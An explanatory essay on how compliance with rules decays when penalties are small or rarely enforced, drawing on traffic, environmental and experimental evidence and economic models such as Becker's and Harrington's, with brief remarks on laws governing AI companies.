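# How compliance with rules changes over time when penalties are small or rarely enforced, and what this implies for AI safety rules

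## What compliance decay is and how it can be measured

Compliance decay is a fall in obedience to a rule after an initial rise. In 2001 New York became the first US state to ban drivers from using handheld phones. Fewer drivers used them at first, but a year later use had returned to its old level, according to RCR Wireless' *N.Y. drivers revert to old behavior in spite of handheld ban*. Anne McCartt, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said this pattern is typical of new traffic laws without vigorous and well-publicised enforcement. Economists and criminologists have looked for similar patterns among polluters, taxpayers and employers. Compliance could also decay under laws that require AI companies to assess and limit severe risks from their models. A company that obeys such a law in its first year may see less reason to do so in its fifth if nobody has checked.

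Compliance means doing what a rule requires. Across a population, the compliance rate is the share of drivers, firms or plants that obey at a given time. For a single firm, compliance is often a matter of degree, as the economist Anthony Heyes notes in a review of the theory, since a plant can exceed an emission limit by a little or a lot. Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, measured the degree for 508 large US chemical plants by dividing each plant's discharge of one common water pollutant by the amount its permit allowed. Between 1995 and 2001, the average ratio was 0.32 and the highest was 9.08. A plant at the average could triple its discharges without violating its permit, and a yes-or-no record of compliance would not show the increase.

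Detection is the discovery of a violation by someone with the power to act on it. A penalty is the punishment that follows, most often a fine. A violation may go unpunished because no inspector comes, because the inspector misses it (Heyes, 1994), or because the inspector finds it but lacks the evidence to penalise the firm. The expected penalty is therefore the chance that the authorities detect and punish a violation, multiplied by the size of the penalty.

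Data on US hazardous waste rules allow a rough estimate of how often violations lead to formal action. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2026), the internal watchdog of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes a standard plan under which inspectors should visit 20% of the large generators of such waste in each state every year. According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, 4,661 of 8,800 inspections from 2020 to 2024 found at least one violation. Agencies took 5,156 enforcement actions, of which only 861 were formal. The rest were informal, including letters of noncompliance. If each formal action followed a different one of those 4,661 inspections, about 18% of the inspections that found a violation led to formal action. With a 20% chance of inspection each year, a generator in violation would then have a little under a 4% chance of formal action each year. The true figure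 depends on how often inspectors miss violations and how often states exceed the planned inspection rate, but it is probably far below the 20% inspection rate.

### The deterrence calculation

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated offending as an ordinary economic choice: a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Earnhart and Friesen give a version for a firm. Complying costs the firm an amount *x*. If it violates the rule instead, it pays a fine *F* with probability *p* and otherwise pays nothing. A firm that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk therefore loses *x* by complying and *p* × *F* on average by violating, and it complies when

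*p* × *F* ≥ *x*, which is the same as *p* ≥ *x* / *F*.

Suppose that complying costs a firm 100 a year and the fine is 1,000. The chance of punishment must be at least 10% for the expected penalty to match the cost of complying. At 5%, the expected penalty is only 50, so the firm saves 50 on average by breaking the rule. The regulator can remove that saving by doubling either the chance of punishment or the fine. At 4%, roughly the figure for hazardous waste above, the fine would have to be 2,500, or 25 times the yearly cost of complying.

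A firm indifferent to risk responds only to the expected fine, which is the chance of being fined multiplied by the size of the fine. Becker showed that a given percentage rise in the chance deters more than the same percentage rise in the fine if offenders like risk, and less if they dislike it. He also pointed out that inspectors and courts cost money while a larger fine costs almost nothing, so if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. He noted obstacles to this, including that judges and juries may refuse to convict. Rules with rare enforcement and small penalties depart from this policy because they lack the heavy fine.

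Compliance costs differ between firms in an industry, so the calculation usually predicts that some firms will comply and others won't. Heyes (1998) expresses the compliance rate as the share of firms whose cost of complying is no greater than the expected penalty. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 200, half the firms comply when the expected penalty is 100. If the expected penalty falls, the drop in compliance depends on how many firms have costs just below the original penalty. For example, if many firms have costs between 90 and 100, nearly all of them would stop complying when the expected penalty fell from 100 to 90.

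The calculation also leaves out the firm's own wish to obey the law, which can keep compliance high even when the penalty is weak. Earnhart and Friesen model this wish as a "warm glow" that a manager gets from complying. If the glow is worth 60 to the manager in the example above, the threat has to cover only the remaining 40, and a 4% chance of the same fine is enough. In their model the glow shrinks as the threat grows, an effect that economists call crowding out. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* (Alm and Shimshack, 2014), a survey of research on pollution, safety and tax, concludes that enforcement deters violations but that deterrence cannot fully explain how firms behave.

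Under Becker's condition, a firm facing the same cost, fine and chance of punishment makes the same choice every year, so compliance decays only if something changes. Often the most likely change is in the firm's estimate of the chance of punishment. Suppose the firm in the example expects a 20% chance when the law takes effect, but the true chance is 5%. It complies at first. After several years without hearing of any fines, it lowers its estimate below 10% and stops complying, although neither the law nor the inspectors have changed. Models with learning or repeated inspection formalize this.

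### Erosion, reversion and rules that never took hold

Decay of this sort, in which the rule and its enforcement stay the same, is erosion. Reversion is decay after a temporary increase in enforcement ends. These terms are similar to two that the criminologist Lawrence Sherman introduced in 1990 for police crackdowns and that *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (Sorg, Haberman and colleagues, 2013) adopts. "Initial deterrence decay" is the fading of a crackdown's effect while it is still running, and "residual deterrence decay" is the fading of its effect afterwards. Sherman's explanation of initial decay is much like the example above, in that offenders overestimate the risk when a crackdown begins and correct themselves as it goes on.

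Some rules show neither pattern because few people ever obeyed them. This is easily mistaken for decay. To tell them apart, an observer has to measure compliance at least before the rule takes effect, soon after and again later. Without the middle measurement, a law that worked for a year looks the same as one that never worked.

The remedy depends on which of these has happened. If compliance erodes because firms have learned how seldom inspectors come, a sterner announcement will probably produce only another short period of compliance. The regulator has to raise the actual chance of punishment or the fine. In a case of reversion, the regulator already has enforcement that worked while it lasted, and can either make it permanent or repeat it. Sherman favoured repetition, and proposed that police rotate short crackdowns at random among many places, so that each one stops before its effect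 wears off and the police still benefit while the effect slowly fades.

Non-compliance from the start may have little to do with penalties. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007), a review for the EPA, cites a survey of Danish livestock farmers in which those who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28% higher than those who did not. Farmers who care about the rules may also make more effort to learn them, which would exaggerate the effect of knowledge, but the review also cites later American research in which facilities under more complex hazardous-waste rules were more likely to break them. Guidance or a simpler rule would help firms that don't understand the rules more than a larger fine would, but it wouldn't help with a firm that understands the rule and has worked out that obeying costs more than the expected penalty.

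It can be hard to tell whether enforcement has stayed the same. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2021) found that between 2006 and 2018 activity grew in key sectors that the EPA regulated, while the agency's capacity to oversee them shrank. Even if the number of inspectors stays constant, each plant is less likely to be visited when there are more plants. A fall in compliance under those conditions is partly a response to weaker enforcement, so it would be wrong to count all of it as erosion.

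Legislators can also weaken the rule. Suppose they raise a discharge limit from 100 units to 150, and plants that used to discharge 95 units now discharge 140. Pollution has risen by almost half, yet every plant still complies. Postponing a deadline or adding an exemption can have the same effect. The compliance rate doesn't reveal the change, and anyone who tracks only pollution will mistake it for compliance decay.

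### Whom enforcement deters, and for how long

Specific deterrence is the effect of a penalty or inspection on the party that received it, and general deterrence is its effect on others who learn of it. General deterrence can be large. Shimshack describes a survey of 233 firms in which 89% of respondents could recall an enforcement action against another firm and 63% had taken an environmental measure in response to one. Yet respondents often could not remember details such as the size of the fine, and the researchers concluded that news of a penalty works more as a reminder or reassurance than as a source of immediate fear.

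The effect of a reminder, such as a fine, fades over time. In an earlier study of pulp and paper mills by Shimshack and a colleague, one additional fine cut violations statewide by about 67% in the following year but by only about 27% the year after. An agency that fined one mill and then took no further action would lose much of the benefit within two years, even though the law remained in force.

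Residual deterrence is the improvement in compliance that remains after extra enforcement ends. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that crackdowns sometimes produce it. It can occur alongside reversion. For example, if a campaign raises compliance from 50% to 80% and the rate is 65% a year after the campaign, half of the gain has reverted and the other half is residual deterrence.

### Problems of measurement

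The number of violations on record depends on how much effort officials put into finding them. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 firms break a rule and that inspectors visit 200 firms at random. They will find about 60 violators. The next year 400 firms break the rule, but the agency halves its inspections, and 100 random visits find about 40. The number of recorded violators has fallen by a third, even though the actual number has risen by a third.

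In this example, dividing violators by visits corrects the error and shows the rate rising from 30% to 40%, but only because the visits were random. Inspectors often go where they expect trouble, and then the rate at which they find violations is a poor guide to the rate among all firms. For instance, more than half of the hazardous-waste inspections described above found a violation, but the 8,800 inspections covered only 5,499 generators, so inspectors visited some more than once, quite possibly those with a record of violations. Targeting can also make inspections look less effective than they are, because visits and violations will appear together in the data if the worst plants receive the most visits. As Shimshack explains, researchers commonly relate compliance in one period to inspections in an earlier one. This reduces the problem, though a plant that violates the rules year after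 year may attract inspectors in both periods.

Random samples of regulated firms would be better, but few exist. *Constructing Environmental Compliance*, by Ho and Honigsberg, discusses a book by Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the EPA, and reports that non-compliance was far more serious than usually assumed wherever the agency sampled at random. In 2021 the agency's inspector general found that its annual enforcement reports did not include rates of non-compliance. The US Government Accountability Office has since urged the agency to use valid probability sampling when it assesses data from the states, and to determine how accurate its national discharge records are, according to a summary on JD Supra.

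Those discharge records come largely from the plants themselves. Facilities with a permit under the US Clean Water Act generally report their own discharges every month, which gives researchers a far fuller series than inspections could but also gives plants a chance to lie. Earnhart and Friesen think this risk is modest in their data, because fewer than 1% of observations lacked a measurement and employees who deliberately misreport can go to prison. The low rate of missing measurements is only weak reassurance, since a plant that lies still reports a figure. Shimshack describes a more troubling result from a study of hazardous waste, in which higher state environmental spending was associated with fewer pollution violations but more record-keeping violations. The plants may have become cleaner, or some may have stopped reporting what would incriminate them. The same doubt applies to any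 self-reported series that stays flat for years, because honest reporting can also decay, and a growing number of false reports would hide a growing number of violations.

Even with perfect data on compliance, measuring what a rule achieves requires a counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. Suppose that 40% of the factories in a region run without a filter. A new rule requires filters, and the share drops to 20%, but five years later it is back at 40%. Over the same period, filters have become more expensive to run, and in a neighbouring region with no such rule the share without one has risen from 40% to 60%. Compliance in the first region has decayed from 80% to 60%, but the share of factories without a filter is still 20 percentage points lower than it would have been without the rule, as it was at the start.

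New York's ban on handheld phone use while driving is a real example of this. In *Long-term effects of handheld cell phone laws on driver handheld cell phone use*, McCartt, Hellinga and colleagues (2010) estimated that handheld use dropped 47% immediately after the ban, but seven years later was only 24% lower than it would have been without one, so by this measure the ban had lost about half of its effect.

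An estimate like this is reliable only if the two places would have followed the same course without the rule, and if enforcement in one doesn't change behaviour in the other. If firms in the comparison region hear about the fines and also reduce their pollution, the gap between the regions narrows and the estimate understates the rule's effect. Shimshack cites one study of air pollution around three American cities in which inspections improved compliance at nearby plants, but only within the same state. This gives some support to using neighbouring states as comparisons, at least for factories.

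## What formal models predict

Economists have extended Becker's calculation to explain why compliance might fall over time, or stay high when the expected penalty seems too low. In their models, firms may be unsure how often inspectors come, regulators may treat repeat violators more harshly or bargain with them, and a regulator may run out of money to prosecute. The predictions depend heavily on the assumptions, and a small change in one number can change the predicted outcome from lasting compliance to none.

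### Learning from quiet quarters

The firm that overestimates the risk of punishment again faces a fine of 1,000 and a compliance cost of 100, this time per quarter. Inspections always detect violations, so the firm complies as long as it thinks the chance of an inspection is at least 10%. It starts with an uncertain estimate of about 20%.

A beta distribution is a standard way to represent such a belief. Its two parameters work like a tally of past experience. With parameters of 2 and 8, the firm behaves as if it had already seen ten quarters, two with an inspection and eight without, so its estimate is 2/10, or 20%. Each new quarter adds one to the tally. After *n* quarters without an inspection, the estimate is

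2 / (10 + *n*).

After ten quiet quarters the estimate is exactly 10%, and after eleven it is 2/21, or about 9.5%. The firm therefore complies for eleven quarters, nearly three years, and breaks the rule in the twelfth. If the true chance of inspection is 2% a quarter, the chance of eleven quiet quarters in a row is 0.98^11, or about 80%. In an industry of such firms, about four in five would stop complying in the twelfth quarter.

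The remaining fifth have had at least one inspection. A firm inspected exactly once has an estimate of 3/(10 + *n*) and complies for 21 quarters. Compliance in this industry would therefore fall in steps. Real firms differ in their costs and initial beliefs, so their overall compliance would decline more gradually.

How fast the estimate falls depends on how confident the firm was in it at the start. A firm with parameters of 20 and 80 also begins with an estimate of 20%, but its estimate would take 101 quiet quarters, more than 25 years, to fall below 10%. Two firms could therefore give the same answer to a survey about inspection risk and still behave differently for decades. Firms are probably less confident in their estimates when both the rule and the agency are new, so learning should matter most in those cases.

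News of a fine can reverse the decline. Suppose the firm reads in the twelfth quarter that a competitor has been fined, and gives this the same weight as an inspection of its own. Its estimate rises from 2/21 to 3/22, or about 14%, and it complies again. Without further news, it keeps complying for nine quarters. If it gives the news only half the weight, its estimate rises to about 12% and it complies for four quarters. A regulator could keep firms like this compliant with one well-publicised fine every year or two.

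A firm that thinks harder about the same news might draw the opposite conclusion. If it knows that the industry has 50 other firms, and assumes that the 49 it heard nothing about were not inspected, it should add one inspection and 49 non-inspections to its tally, which lowers its estimate to 3/71, or about 4%. Publicity works in this model when firms notice the fine and ignore how many others were not inspected. This is plausible because respondents in the survey described earlier often remembered that another firm had been punished but not the details.

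Publicised punishments can also deter firms that make no such error. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilme and Garrett, 2019) models a regulator that must spend resources to begin enforcement, for example on hiring specialists, researching the industry and coordinating staff. Firms that see a conviction can infer that the regulator has already spent these resources and may still be inspecting, so offending falls for a while and then rises again.

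In the learning model, compliance decays only if firms begin by overestimating the risk. If they underestimate it, they raise their estimate as they are inspected, and compliance rises. If the firm in the example was right at first that the chance of inspection is 20% a quarter, it has only about a 9% chance of going eleven quarters without a visit. Over time, its estimate will settle near 20%. A regulator can also keep firms uncertain by deliberately randomising, as in models cited in *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000).

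Firms must also be able to observe inspections. Suppose officials check written reports at their desks and contact only violators. A firm that complies will hear nothing whether they check 2% of reports or 50%, so it can learn about the inspection rate only by breaking the rule.

Firms may also learn to hide violations. Heyes describes his own earlier model, in which a firm can spend money to make its plant harder to inspect. It might build clean but useless sections, so that an inspector who samples a few parts of the site is less likely to find the illegal outlet. In the United States, where inspectors must begin outside the perimeter fence, it might buy more land around the plant. More frequent inspections make this spending more worthwhile, but rebuilding a plant takes time. Compliance therefore improves at first when inspections become more frequent, then loses part of that improvement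 as firms adapt. Heyes offers this as an alternative to the theory that reforms fade because of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the firms they oversee.

More thorough inspections have the opposite effect in his model. They reduce what firms gain from concealment, so firms gradually move to plants that are easier to inspect, and the benefit of thorough inspections grows over time. This assumes that a careful inspector can see through concealment. If firms can defeat a thorough inspection as cheaply as a quick one, the advantage disappears.

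### Harrington's model of targeted enforcement

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why firms often comply when the expected penalty is below the cost of complying. In the data he collected for Connecticut, which Heyes summarises, officials issued notices for about 800 violations of pollution rules in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, and the average penalty was $221. Economists now call the combination of low penalties and high compliance the Harrington paradox.

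Harrington's explanation was targeted enforcement, in which the regulator divides firms into a good-record group, which it seldom inspects, and a poor-record group, which it inspects often and fines heavily. If inspectors catch a good-record firm breaking the rule, the regulator moves it to the poor-record group, and the firm has some chance of returning if they later find it complying.

Suppose that complying costs a firm 100 per period. Inspectors visit a good-record firm 10% of the time and do not fine it for a violation. They visit a poor-record firm 50% of the time and fine it 150 for a violation. A poor-record firm that passes an inspection has a 20% chance of returning to the good-record group. The firm's discount factor is 0.95, so it treats a cost of 100 next period like a cost of 95 today.

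The expected fine in the poor-record group is 75, less than the 100 that complying costs. A firm that looked only at the current period would therefore violate in both groups. Now suppose it violates in the good-record group and complies in the poor-record group. Let *G* and *P* be its total discounted costs when it starts in the good-record and the poor-record group. Then

*G* = 0.95 × (0.9 × *G* + 0.1 × *P*)

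*P* = 100 + 0.95 × (0.1 × *G* + 0.9 × *P*).

The 0.1 in the second line is the 50% chance of an inspection multiplied by the 20% chance of returning. Solving the two equations gives *G* of about 792 and *P* of about 1,208. A firm that always violated would never leave the poor-record group once it got there, and would lose 75 every period, for a total of 75/0.05, or 1,500. Always complying would cost 100/0.05, or 2,000. Complying only in the poor-record group is the cheapest policy.

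The reason is that a poor-record firm gains more from complying than just avoiding a fine. Complying costs it 25 more than the expected fine, but gives it a 10% chance of moving to the good-record group, where its future costs are about 417 lower. After discounting, that chance is worth about 40. Economists call this extra incentive leverage. In the good-record group, complying would also save the firm about 40, by avoiding a 10% chance of moving to the poor-record group. Because complying costs 100, far more than it saves, the firm violates until inspectors catch it.

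A firm in either group has a 10% chance of moving to the other each period, so in the long run it spends half its time in each group and complies half the time. It never pays a fine, because it violates only while in the group that faces no fine. Inspectors visit the average firm in 30% of periods. If the regulator instead inspected every firm at that rate and charged the same fine of 150, the expected fine for a violation would be 45 and no firm would comply.

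Compliance can fall before it settles at its steady long-run rate. Suppose a regulator introduces the rule with intensive inspections and treats every firm as if it had a poor record. All firms comply in the first period. As some firms earn good records, compliance drops to 90% in the second period, 82% in the third and 66% in the sixth, then levels off near 50%. The policy hasn't changed and no firm has learned anything new, but total inspections have fallen because more firms have good records. If every firm started with a good record, compliance would begin at zero and rise towards 50%.

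The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the chance of returning were 10% instead of 20%, the opportunity to return would be worth slightly less than the 25 it costs, and firms in the poor-record group would stop complying for good. If return were certain after one passed inspection, firms would comply in that group but leave it so quickly that they complied only a sixth of the time overall. A firm would always violate if it cared too little about the future (a discount factor below about 0.83) or if its cost of complying were above about 124.

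These limits are a special case of the general result in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006). In the model, firms with very low compliance costs always comply, those with high costs never do, and those in between move in and out of compliance as inspectors catch and clear them. When Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme on students, violations rose with the cost of complying but did not jump at the predicted thresholds. In a real industry, then, a small mistake in setting the return chance might reduce compliance without ending it.

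A regulator also has to know roughly what compliance costs in order to choose good numbers. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that their costs are known, and may not hold otherwise. In the example, a regulator that expected costs of 100 would get no lasting compliance from a firm whose costs were 130.

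Another economist, Joseph Greenberg, proposed a third group for habitual offenders, which firms could never leave. The threat of permanent scrutiny can greatly reduce violations, but Cason and Gangadharan point out that the scheme fails if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator. Every firm would eventually be put in the third group by mistake, and the regulator would have to inspect all of them every period. Harrington's original scheme works better when inspectors make such errors because firms can recover their good records.

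Firms might also escape their records by moving operations into a new subsidiary, which would start with a clean record if the regulator keeps records by legal entity. The leverage in Harrington's model would then be much weaker than calculated. Large companies sometimes already place their riskiest operations in a subsidiary with few assets, which Heyes discusses as a way to limit what a court can collect.

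Coria and Zhang (2015), in *The Harrington Paradox Squared*, propose that the regulator group firms by whether they have adopted cleaner technology, as well as by their past violations. This gives firms another reason to invest in such technology, and over time more firms pollute less and violate less. This compliance gain should last longer than one that depends on a firm's current group, because a firm is unlikely to remove equipment it has already paid for.

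### Tolerating some violations

A regulator may overlook a violation because it is lazy, because it has been captured by the industry it oversees, or because it is trading leniency for compliance elsewhere. Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman (1999) modeled this kind of trade, which they call regulatory dealing. Suppose a firm must obey two rules. Complying with each costs 15, and the largest fine for breaking each is 10. Even if the regulator catches every violation, the firm would rather break both rules and pay 20 in fines than spend 30 to comply with both.

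The regulator can do better by offering to ignore one violation if the firm obeys the other rule. The firm then pays only 15, so it accepts, and its compliance rate rises from zero to 50%. The regulator collects no fines, so an outsider who compared the fines with the cost of complying would be puzzled that the firm complied.

The same offer can reduce compliance. If complying with each rule cost 8, the firm would obey both without a deal, since each fine is 10. Offered the deal, it would obey only one and save 8. The regulator usually doesn't know which kind of firm it faces, so whether offering the deal helps depends on how common each kind is.

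For example, suppose firms' costs of complying with each rule are spread evenly between 0 and 40, and a firm's costs for the two rules are unrelated. With a fine of 10 per violation, the compliance rate is 25%. If the regulator offers every firm the deal, the three-quarters with at least one cost below 20 accept. Each of them obeys one of its two rules, so compliance rises to 37.5%. With a fine of 20, compliance is 50% with or without the deal. With a fine of 30, the deal lowers compliance from 75% to 50%. Offering the deal makes sense only where fines are low compared with the cost of complying, and it gains little when fines are very small because few firms accept.

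Compliance under a deal can last indefinitely because it doesn't depend on firms overestimating any risk, but the regulator must be able to keep its promise. In the United States, several environmental laws allow private citizens to sue polluters. If the total fine for a violation stays capped at 10 and an environmental group sues over the violation the regulator had agreed to ignore, the firm pays 15 to obey one rule and 10 for breaking the other. That total of 25 is more than the 20 it would pay for breaking both, so it stops complying altogether. Heyes concludes that private lawsuits could reduce compliance under either dealing or Harrington's scheme, although they would increase it if the regulator inspected firms at random.

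Leniency may also encourage firms to report their own violations. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna (1999) in which pollution equipment sometimes breaks down and a firm that reports this must fix it. If the repair costs 50 and the expected penalty for concealing the failure is 80, the firm reports when the fine for a reported failure is below 30. Raising that fine from 20 to 40 would lead the firm to conceal the failure and leave the equipment broken.

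The learning described above can undermine this explanation for high compliance. If the firm in the example lowers its estimate of the penalty for concealment from 80 to 60, a fine of 20 is no longer low enough, and the firm stops both reporting and repairing. Reported violations would fall as actual compliance got worse.

### Tipping

A regulator with a fixed budget can punish one violator severely but not a thousand. Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, show how this can make compliance collapse suddenly. In their model, the regulator detects every violation, but the penalty depends on how much it spends prosecuting each case. Firms expect the same penalty in each period as in the last.

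In one example, 1,000 firms must each spend $20,000 per period to comply. The regulator has a prosecution budget of $100,000, and the penalty for a violation is twice what it spends on the case, up to a legal maximum. With ten violators, it can spend $10,000 on each and impose a penalty of $20,000, which equals the cost of complying. With eleven, the penalty falls to about $18,000. All the firms see that violating is now cheaper than complying, and in the next period they all violate. The regulator can then spend only $100 on each, so the penalty falls to $200.

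This can happen by accident. Suppose that each firm that intends to comply has a 0.8% chance of violating the rule by mistake, perhaps because a subordinate neglected a procedure. On average, eight firms will violate the rule each period, but there is an 18% chance that more than ten will. The regulator has a more than 95% chance of losing control at some point in 15 periods.

Restoring compliance costs much more than maintaining it. When all other firms comply, a budget of slightly more than $10,000 is enough to deter a single firm from violating. Once all 1,000 firms violate, the regulator needs more than $10 million to make the threat credible against all of them. It needs the larger budget only temporarily, but returning to the original budget will not restore compliance.

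Nyborg and Telle argue that warnings protect against such accidents. If a firm can avoid prosecution by correcting a violation after a warning, it faces a penalty only when it makes a mistake twice. The chance of this is 0.8% of 0.8%, or about 1 in 16,000, and the chance that more than ten firms do so at once is negligible. Firms don't wait for a warning before complying because, in the model, proving that they have corrected a violation costs extra.

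Nyborg and Telle assume that inspectors find every violation. They acknowledge that warnings may be less useful where detection is the main difficulty, since a firm that expects to go unnoticed for years has little reason to comply before the first warning. They also treat mistakes as independent. A confusing new rule could lead hundreds of firms to make the same mistake at once, which would make a collapse in compliance more likely than they calculated. But a government that could quickly increase the prosecution budget might prevent such a collapse.

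Reputation could work the same way. Nyborg and Telle suggest that the press may cover the prosecution of one firm at length but give little attention to the hundredth. Bad publicity could then keep everyone compliant even if the maximum fine is below the cost of complying, as long as violations stay rare. John Scholz, whose work Heyes cites, argued that people are more likely to comply when those around them do. If so, occasional bursts of intense enforcement could work better than a steady programme, because each burst might raise compliance to a level that sustains itself.

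*Cutting Corners or Saving Lives* (Polyak and Zdyrski, 2026) models American drug companies, their regulators and the public. Firms either comply or cut corners, regulators either inspect or stay passive, and members of the public either scrutinise firms or ignore them. In each group, the more rewarding choice spreads, and it spreads faster when its advantage is larger. Firms that comply gain subsidies and avoid fines and public anger, but they bear the cost of complying, which rises steeply with delays and paperwork. Regulators benefit from inspecting only if there are enough violators to catch, which the paper estimates to be more than 10% of firms.

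Under these assumptions, compliance rises and falls in cycles. When more than 90% of firms comply, regulators lose interest and inspect less. Cutting corners then becomes profitable, and compliance falls. Once it drops below 90%, regulators return. In a simulation based on conditions in 2010, compliance swings between about 65% and 99%. If regulators react a year and a half late, it falls as low as 55%. This decay resembles reversion more than erosion because enforcement weakens first, although nobody planned for the enforcement to be temporary.

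Restoring compliance also takes a larger incentive than keeping it. Polyak and Zdyrski simulated one industry in which 95% of firms complied at the start and another in which 5% did, and varied the subsidy for compliance. A subsidy of 0.325 on the model's scale was enough to have more than 90% of firms in the first industry complying after 150 time units, each roughly a year. The second industry needed 0.35. The difference is about 8%, far smaller than the thousandfold difference in Nyborg and Telle's example, and it has another cause. The industry with few compliant firms recovers slowly because there are so few successful firms to imitate, not because it is stuck in a stable state of violation.

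The data give the drug model little support. Polyak and Zdyrski estimated eight constants from eight observations between 2010 and 2024, and four of the estimates ended at limits they had set in advance. The data also cover only a small part of the model's cycle, which lasts about a century. Their compliance index fell from 0.85 in 2016 to 0.25 in 2024, but it is based partly on recalls and warning letters, which may increase when regulators look harder, and their index of regulatory activity rose over the same period. Polyak and Zdyrski suggest that technology firms might likewise accept fines as a business expense if AI safety testing became too burdensome. They are extrapolating, since neither their model nor their data include AI companies.

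### How to tell the models apart

How firms behave after passing an inspection would help distinguish learning from targeted enforcement. In the learning model, any visit raises a firm's estimate of the risk, so it becomes more likely to comply even if the inspector found nothing wrong. In Harrington's model, a firm that passes may return to the good-record group, where it immediately starts violating the rules. The learning model also predicts that firms new to an industry will comply more than similar firms that have gone years without a visit. If the regulator announced the true inspection rate, this difference should quickly disappear.

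Concealment would widen the gap between the violations found in routine inspections and those found in unusually thorough ones at the same plants. If firms were learning only that inspections are rare, inspectors would find more violations over time in both kinds of inspection.

Regulatory dealing predicts that a single firm would reliably obey some rules and openly break others without punishment. If the regulator or a private group began to penalise the tolerated violations, the firm's compliance with the other rules would get worse. None of the other models predicts this.

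In Nyborg and Telle's model, the number of violators jumps, then the average penalty falls, and then compliance collapses across the whole industry. Even firms with spotless records and recent inspections would stop complying, and restoring the old budget would not make them comply again. In Polyak and Zdyrski's model, compliance moves in cycles that begin when inspections fall while compliance is near its peak, and it recovers once enough inspectors return.

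## What controlled experiments show

Experimenters can hold a rule, its fine and the chance of inspection fixed to see whether compliance still falls. Real enforcement is rarely this steady, because regulators' budgets and priorities change from year to year. One of the clearest examples of falling compliance comes from a game that villagers in rural Colombia played for money in 1998.

### A firewood quota in Colombia

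In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (1999), Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis recruited 112 people from three areas where households depend on local forests, and put them in groups of eight. In each round, every player privately chose how many months, from zero to eight, to spend gathering firewood, and earned a wage for the remaining months. Firewood paid better than wage work, but gathering it eroded the soil and dirtied the water that the whole group used. After each round, a monitor announced the group's total months of gathering, and players looked up their earnings in a table.

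The group did best if everyone gathered for one month, which earned each player 645 points a round. But each player could earn more by gathering for longer. If the other seven each gathered for two months, a player who gathered for three earned 652 points and one who gathered for eight earned 776. If all eight players cared only about their own earnings, they would each end up gathering for six months and earning 155 points. The researchers paid one peso per point, and the average player earned 7,884 pesos in a session of about two hours, slightly more than a day's minimum wage.

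Each group first played 8 to 11 rounds with no rule and no talking. Players gathered for a little over four months on average, which was between the purely selfish and fully cooperative levels. The researchers then changed the game without warning. In five groups they imposed a quota of one month. After each round a monitor rolled a die and, if the number was even, picked one of the eight players at random and checked that player's choice, so each player had a 1 in 16 chance of inspection per round. The fine was 100 points for every month above the quota. The other nine groups had no quota, but their members could talk for three minutes between rounds.

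The expected fine was only 6.25 points per extra month, so players could still expect to earn more points by breaking the quota. For example, when the other seven players gathered for a total of 28 months, a player who gathered for four months instead of one gained 53 points and faced an expected fine of about 19.

The table shows the average number of months players spent gathering. The figures for the middle rounds are calculated from the averages that Cardenas and colleagues report for all nine rounds.

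| | Last three rounds before the change | First three rounds after | Middle three | Last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with the quota | 4.13 | 2.60 | 3.47 | 4.13 |
| Groups that could talk | 4.40 | 3.70 | 3.35 | 3.54 |

In the first round under the quota, the average fell below two months. Since the first three rounds averaged 2.60, the second and third must have averaged more than 2.9, so the quota began to lose its effect almost at once. By the last three rounds, players were gathering exactly as much as before the quota, even though the rule, the fine and the chance of inspection had not changed. Talking reduced gathering less than the quota did at first, but its effect lasted.

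*Centralized and Decentralized Management of Local Common Pool Resources* (Velez, Murphy and Stranlund, 2006), a later review of such experiments, reports that the quota worked in the initial rounds but quickly lost its effect as players realised how weak the consequences were. The averages support the claim that the quota worked at first. However, one of the five groups didn't follow the pattern. In the last three rounds, its members each earned 641 points per round, almost the 645 they would have earned if they had all obeyed the quota, while players in the other four groups earned 296. That group had also cooperated more before the quota, when its members earned about 520 points a round and the others earned 373.

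The claim about what players realised is an inference, because Cardenas and colleagues recorded players' choices but not their beliefs about the fine or about each other.

### Learning or crowding out

The learning model described earlier doesn't quite fit this game, because the players knew the odds of inspection from the start and had no reason to revise them. They may still have needed experience to grasp what those odds meant. Over nine rounds, a player had about a 56% chance of never facing an inspection. Players could also learn whether others were cheating, because the group's total could not exceed eight months if everyone obeyed the quota. A player who was willing to obey only if the others did would have stopped obeying after seeing a higher total, whatever the fine.

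Cardenas and colleagues favour the explanation that the quota crowded out, or weakened, the players' own concern for the group. They cite a study in which Swiss residents were about twice as willing to accept nuclear waste in their community out of public spirit as when offered compensation. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a similar result in day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. A common interpretation is that parents saw the fine as a price for arriving late. A rule might also crowd out a sense of duty by making people feel that the authorities are now responsible for the problem.

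Crowding out does the most harm when the incentive is small. Suppose complying costs a manager 50, but doing the right thing gives the manager satisfaction worth 60, so the manager complies without any threat. A new rule then adds an expected fine of 10 and cuts the satisfaction to 30. The fine and the remaining satisfaction total only 40, less than the cost of complying, so the manager stops. If the satisfaction fell no further, an expected fine of 20 would be enough to restore compliance.

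To test for crowding out, Cardenas and colleagues measured the gap between each player's choice and the choice that would have earned that player the most, given what the others did. They treated a larger gap as a sign of more concern for the group. In the groups with the quota, the gap shrank from 3.53 months just before the quota to 1.66 months in the last three rounds, which they took as evidence that players had become more selfish.

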